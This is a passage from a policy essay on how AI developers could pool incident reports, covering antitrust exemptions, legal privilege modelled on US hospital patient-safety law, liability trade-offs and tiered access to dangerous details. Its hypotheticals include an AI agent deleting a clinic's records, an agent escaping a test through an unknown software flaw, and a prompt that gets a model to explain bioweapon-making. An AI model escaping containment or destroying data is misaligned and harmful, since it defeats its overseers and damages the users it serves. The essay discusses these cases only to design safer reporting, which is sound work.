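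That distinction makes much of the criticism a weaker objection to pooling. The carmakers' case, the engineers' case and the argument about moats all concern companies that agree to compete less, and developers can tell one another about failures without agreeing to that. Congress could pass the bill's protection for sharing without its protection for delay, which would answer most of the critics and still give a pool the protection it needs.

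Other sceptics think developers already have enough freedom. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The record supports this. The Forum's exchange has operated since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models that year. In July 2026 Irregular told several competing developers about the same fault within days of learning of it. The bill's supporters cite no antitrust case over an exchange of AI safety information. In March a White House official said enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But private plaintiffs could still sue, and an administration's attitude can change.

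Antitrust law also can't explain why a developer keeps its failures from everyone. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can publish an account of its own incident without coordinating with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in July. Google stayed silent until September, but its reported reasons did not include antitrust law.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent." But they might have other reasons to stay silent. In the earlier example of four developers, each one lost 10 points by sharing a lesson. If antitrust fear accounted for 3 of those points, an exemption would reduce the loss to 7, and every developer would still do better by saying nothing.

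## Liability, confidentiality and the privilege given to hospital error reports

An antitrust exemption would let developers talk to one another more freely, but it would not stop anyone from using what they write against them. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers at a rival company need those details, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would also want them to prove what the company knew.

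US hospitals have had the same problem for decades. In 2005 Congress tried to solve it by keeping many of their error reports out of court, hoping that hospitals would then share them. The results offer some evidence of how much legal protection can increase candour.

### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment records. The developer's engineers note in their report that the agent did something similar in a test two months earlier. That detail would be very useful to a rival, but very damaging to the developer if the clinic sues.

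The clinic can ask for the report in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the judge finds the report admissible, the jury can read it. If the developer sent a copy to a government agency, a journalist might also get it through a public-records request.

The law can protect the developer in several ways, which differ in how much they take from the clinic.

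| Protection | What it does for the developer | What the clinic can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Stops officials or other recipients from passing the report on | Demand the report in discovery, and sue |
| Privilege | Keeps the report out of discovery and out of evidence | Sue, using other evidence such as the agent's logs |
| Safe harbor from liability | Blocks specified claims or penalties | Bring only the claims that the safe harbor leaves open |

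Companies can obtain some privilege without a special law by putting lawyers in charge of an investigation. US courts generally protect confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, as well as documents prepared because of expected litigation. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the protection for communications to a drug company's internal investigation, but that protection did not cover the underlying facts.

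A company that wants to keep this protection has reason to limit who sees the findings and how much anyone writes down. Showing a document to an outsider can forfeit the privilege, so a lawyer will probably advise against sending it to a competitor. The law firm Carlton Fields describes hospitals in much the same position in *Pennsylvania Court Sets Out New Work Product Privilege Considerations*. After a patient is harmed, a hospital wants to find the cause but also has to prepare for a lawsuit.

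### When it pays not to look

A company can avoid creating a damaging report by not investigating. Reporting laws can add to this incentive, because their deadlines usually depend on what a company has discovered.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's old test records contain a serious incident nobody has noticed. If the developer searches the records, it will find any such incident and have to report it, which will cost $20 million in claims and lost business. If it does not search, there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover the incident, which will then cost $40 million because the developer will also look careless.

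| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Search, with no legal protection | 30% × $20 million = $6 million |
| Do not search | 30% × 10% × $40 million = $1.2 million |
| Search, if a privilege cuts the cost of a reported incident to $3 million | 30% × $3 million = $0.9 million |

Without protection, the developer saves $4.8 million by not looking. A privilege could reverse this. Making it more expensive not to look could also reverse it, but just to break even, the cost of an incident that outsiders discover would have to rise from $40 million to $200 million, or the chance of outside discovery from 10% to 50%.

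These invented figures omit the benefit of repairing a fault before it does more damage, which may be worth far more than the legal savings. Courts can also hold a company responsible for what a careful company would have known, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. Anthropic searched its old records in July 2026 despite the risks, but a developer with weaker finances, or more reason to expect bad news, might decide differently.

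### How the hospital privilege works

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 followed the report *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and blamed most errors on faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. Hospitals could learn about faulty systems from one another, but they feared that anything they wrote would be used in a malpractice case.

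The act created patient safety organizations (PSOs), which collect error reports from hospitals and other providers and look for ways to prevent similar errors. Health insurers and regulators cannot run one. A PSO must have contracts with more than one provider, so the act was designed to pool reports across providers. Hospitals can choose whether to join.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike. The nurse reports the error in the hospital's internal safety system, and the hospital sends the report and its own analysis to a patient safety organization (PSO). The PSO finds similar cases at other hospitals and advises all its members to store the vials apart. It can also send the data to a national database after a contractor removes identifying details, so the federal health department never sees the identifiable version.

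Under 42 U.S.C. § 299b-22, nobody can obtain the protected material through a subpoena, discovery or a public-records request, or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The protection continues after the hospital shares the material with its patient safety organization (PSO). Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable report faces a penalty of up to $10,000. A hospital cannot punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

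The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or information that exists separately from the safety system. The patient's lawyer can therefore get the chart that shows the dose, but not the hospital's analysis of why the nurse gave it. Privileged material can be disclosed for use in a criminal case, but only if a judge first examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

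### Courts disagree about what it covers

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a patient died of complications after elective spine surgery, and a surgical nurse filed a report through the hospital's safety system the same day. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover such a report, because state rules already required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports.

Florida's courts went further. In 2004, the state's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, including those involving other patients. When that right came into conflict with the federal privilege, the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold the records by putting them in its federal reporting system (*Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, 2017, Justia).

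A federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege in 2024, in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (FindLaw). A doctor dismissed after surgical errors wanted the hospital's files on colleagues who had also made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the files because it also used them for other purposes. The appeals court found that, under the act, those other uses did not remove the privilege.

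Two state courts then reached different results 15 days apart. In *McGehee v. Farber* (2026), decided on March 4, the North Carolina Court of Appeals ordered a hospital to hand over an incident report about a man who died the day after his discharge. The hospital had sent the report to its PSO, but it also used such reports for routine quality improvement and had not shown that it created this one for the PSO. In *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2026), decided on March 19, the Pennsylvania Superior Court let a hospital withhold three analyses that it had never sent to a PSO. The hospital had mixed up fetal remains, and the parents had received the wrong ashes.

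The decisions relied mainly on different parts of the act's definition, so they do not strictly contradict each other. One part protects documents made for a PSO, and the other protects analysis within a hospital's own safety system. But a nurse filling in a form after a death can hardly be expected to predict which part a judge will apply. According to MedCity News, an earlier Pennsylvania panel refused to protect an event report and a root-cause analysis at another hospital.

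*An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts and litigants misunderstand the act. Whichever reading is right, the uncertainty is harmful because staff must decide how frankly to write their reports long before a judge rules on whether they are privileged.

### A required report needs its own protection

The Kentucky decision illustrates a risk of requiring AI developers to pool incident data. Under the 2005 act, documents that hospitals must file with the state are not privileged, so hospitals often keep two sets of records. In the 2024 case, the hospital prepared its mandatory reports to Florida separately, without using files from its protected database. An AI law that copied the 2005 act but made reporting compulsory could remove the protection it was meant to provide. To avoid this, the law would have to state expressly that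 the required reports are privileged.

Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report both serious events and near misses, and it protects documents prepared solely for that purpose. Hospitals report serious events to the health department and a separate Patient Safety Authority, but report near misses only to the Authority. A state can therefore require near-miss reports without sending them to the department that regulates hospitals.

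The Bryn Mawr case shows how such a law can fail to protect a company that reports too much. The hospital's safety officer thought the mix-up was reportable, and the hospital filed a report with the state. The court held that the state law covered only the "clinical care of a patient" and that the mix-up did not qualify, so the parents could have the report. The judges reasoned that if the hospital's own belief were enough, it could hide any document it wished.

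A vague definition of a near miss would expose AI developers to the same risk. A clear definition would help, and so would protecting reports that a developer reasonably believed it had to file. Judges could still refuse to protect a report with no plausible connection to safety.

### Did the hospital programme work?

A 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Patient Safety Organizations*) found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO, and 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. Hospitals that chose to take part might be inclined to think well of the programme, but this is still some evidence that pooling helped locally.

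The national part of the programme did much worse. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) counted 108 PSOs in 2023. Of the 74 that answered a survey, 44 said they worked with hospitals, and only 3 of those had sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO said it alone collected 500,000.

Fear of legal consequences explains part of this. Some hospitals doubted that the privilege would hold up in court, and some worried that the health department would punish them for what they submitted. But the database also accepted reports only in a standard format that about half of the patient safety organizations (PSOs) serving hospitals did not use. Those PSOs had to pay to convert their data and got little in return, because the database's analysis was often too general to be useful. Even a perfect privilege would not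 have solved that problem.

There is little research on whether the programme made care safer across the country. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients (mostly people aged 65 and over) suffered harm in 2008, when PSOs began operating, and 25% in 2018. The 2018 figure came from a sample of 770 patients, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone could explain the small fall. Harm might have increased without the programme, but nobody has shown this.

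By March 2026, the department had carried out recommendations to clarify how it protects and uses data in the national database and to involve patients more, according to HHS OIG. It had not finished improving the technology or coordinating the programme with its other safety efforts.

### Errors that hospitals never record

A PSO can analyse only what hospitals notice. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general's staff independently reviewed the care of patients treated in 2018, identified harm, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. The counts below combine figures from Advisory Board and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

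| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm events in the follow-up | 266, at 154 hospitals |
| Not captured by the hospital | 49% |
| Unclear whether captured | 16% |
| Captured | 94 events, or 35% |
| Captured events with enough information to follow further | 48 |
| Of those 48, investigated | 17 |
| Of those 48, followed by an improvement | 11 |

If hospitals treated the other captured events the same way, only about 8% of all harm events led to an improvement. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. Mandatory reporting added little. Hospitals had to report only 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that they did not consistently report even those.

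An earlier HHS OIG study found that incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of harm events. The newer study also counted harm detected in other ways, such as by reviewing medical records, so the two percentages do not show that staff became more willing to report. Administrators in the earlier study said that staff did not consider 61% of all the events reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported in that case.

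Administrators may have been reluctant to mention fear of lawsuits, but their answers suggest that a privilege solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't help a nurse recognise an event as harm. Most of the events in the newer study were found through record reviews or real-time monitoring, which is another reason for AI developers to search their agents' logs automatically.

### Protection for accident reports and AI reports

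Federal law limits the legal use of NTSB accident reports in a different way from the 2005 act. It bars plaintiffs from using any part of a report in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB applies this bar to the board's report, including its findings about cause, but lets plaintiffs use its investigators' factual reports. Families suing over the 2025 collision near Reagan Airport could therefore use the investigators' radar data, but not the board's conclusion that the FAA was at fault.

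The California and New York AI laws protect incident reports less than the hospital privilege does. They exempt the state's copy of a report from public-records requests, but they do not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's copy in discovery.

Proposals for AI safe harbors, such as the pilot programs that GovAI recommends, could offer more protection. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework." On a narrow reading, filing a report could not leave a company worse off, but the company would remain liable for the harm itself. A broader version might excuse the company from liability for the harm because it had reported it, which would be far harder to justify. NASA's aviation reporting system waives some penalties for pilots who report promptly, but it does not stop injured passengers from suing an airline.

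### Candour against deterrence

Supporters of legal protection can argue that victims lose very little. If a company would never have written a frank report without a privilege, the privilege deprives nobody of evidence, and the report may prevent the next injury. The argument is most persuasive for near misses, because nobody has yet been hurt and there is usually no lawsuit to obstruct.

But a near miss can later become evidence. In the earlier example, the clinic would want to show that the agent had already deleted records in a test, which would suggest that the developer knew of the danger and released the agent anyway. If the developer's only account of that test was a privileged report, the clinic might lose a case it deserved to win.

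Weaker lawsuits also give companies less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a $6 million safeguard would prevent a failure that would cause $10 million of damage. If victims would win 80% of the time, the developer expects to pay $8 million without the safeguard, so buying it saves money. If a privilege shields so much evidence that victims would win only 40% of the time, the expected payment falls to $4 million, and the safeguard costs the developer more than it saves.

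Liability matters more where regulators have little power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal body would test models before release but could not block them. It treats liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. A privilege for reports would fit that position as long as victims could still sue and prove their case with other evidence.

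Companies may also abuse the protection. Experts at a patient safety group told the inspector general that hospitals may be using the 2005 act to avoid accountability, for example by sending a report to a PSO only to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens or how often. A pool of AI incidents would tempt developers in the same way, particularly if they decided for themselves which documents belonged in it.

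### Protecting the report but not the facts

The usual compromise is to protect what people write for the safety system but not the original evidence. In the 2024 appeals case, the judges noted that the fact of an adverse incident is not privileged, and that the dismissed doctor could still question the people who made the decisions. Pennsylvania's law likewise leaves information available from its original source, even if a safety committee has also seen it.

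Applied to the clinic's case, the compromise might work like this:

| Material | Could the clinic get it? |
|---|---|
| Logs of what the agent did | Yes |
| The model version, permissions and instructions in use that day | Yes |
| Records of the earlier test | Yes |
| Testimony from engineers about what they saw | Yes |
| The analysis that engineers wrote for the pool | No |
| Comments on that analysis from other developers | No |

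The clinic could prove that the agent had failed before without seeing the engineers' opinions about why. Federal evidence rules also generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, so the developer could fix the agent promptly without strengthening the clinic's case.

This works reasonably well for hospitals because they have to keep medical records. The California and New York AI laws don't require developers to keep an agent's logs, so a privilege could protect a developer's analysis after the underlying evidence was gone. Lawmakers who offered a privilege would need to add a duty to preserve that evidence. Even with the logs, a small clinic might struggle to understand thousands of pages of an agent's activity while the developer's own explanation remained privileged. The privilege would be fairer if developers had to give victims a plain factual account of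 the incident.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A privilege keeps a report out of court, but a developer might still worry about what competitors or attackers would do with it. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires state officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety when they pass incident reports on. That requirement doesn't specify which details another developer should receive.

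The Frontier Model Forum wants actionable information to reach "the right sets of actors", which implies that different people should see different things. Suppose an agent escapes a test by exploiting a software flaw that nobody knew about. The working attack would help criminals, but other developers may be using the same software. Tiered access could divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What they would receive | When |
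|---|---|---|
| The software's maker | The full method of attack | Immediately |
| Every developer in the pool | What the agent was doing, signs to look for in logs and a temporary defence | Within days |
| Approved engineers at developers that use the software | Enough detail to test their own systems | After agreeing to security rules |
| Independent investigators | Full logs, on a secure system | On request |
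| The public | What happened, who was affected and what changed | After the repair, or earlier if people need to protect themselves |

Once the software's maker had repaired the flaw and users had installed the update, the pool could release more detail to everyone.

Some dangers cannot be fixed by a set date. If a prompt gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, other developers need the prompt, but not the model's answer, to test their own models. The pool could give the prompt to a few approved engineers and tell everyone else only which kind of safeguard failed.

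Restricting access in this way also has a drawback, because a pool could have good security reasons to exclude small developers, which have the most to learn from it. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a dangerous method, sharing it with 6 companies creates an 11% chance of at least one leak, and sharing it with 50 creates a 64% chance. Giving small developers tests to run, instead of the method itself, would reduce this conflict between security and learning.

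Developers could also use secrecy as an excuse not to share details, as Tesla's routine withholding of crash narratives suggests. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, California lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. A pool could apply the same rule to incident reports and let its neutral operator compare the redacted reports with the originals.

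The inspector general's advice to the hospital programme offers another way to limit what each company discloses. In a federated system, every participant runs the same search on its own records and shares only the results. Developers could check their logs for a rival's failure without handing them over. But someone independent would have to check that each developer had searched all the relevant records, because a company that had barely looked could also report zero matches.
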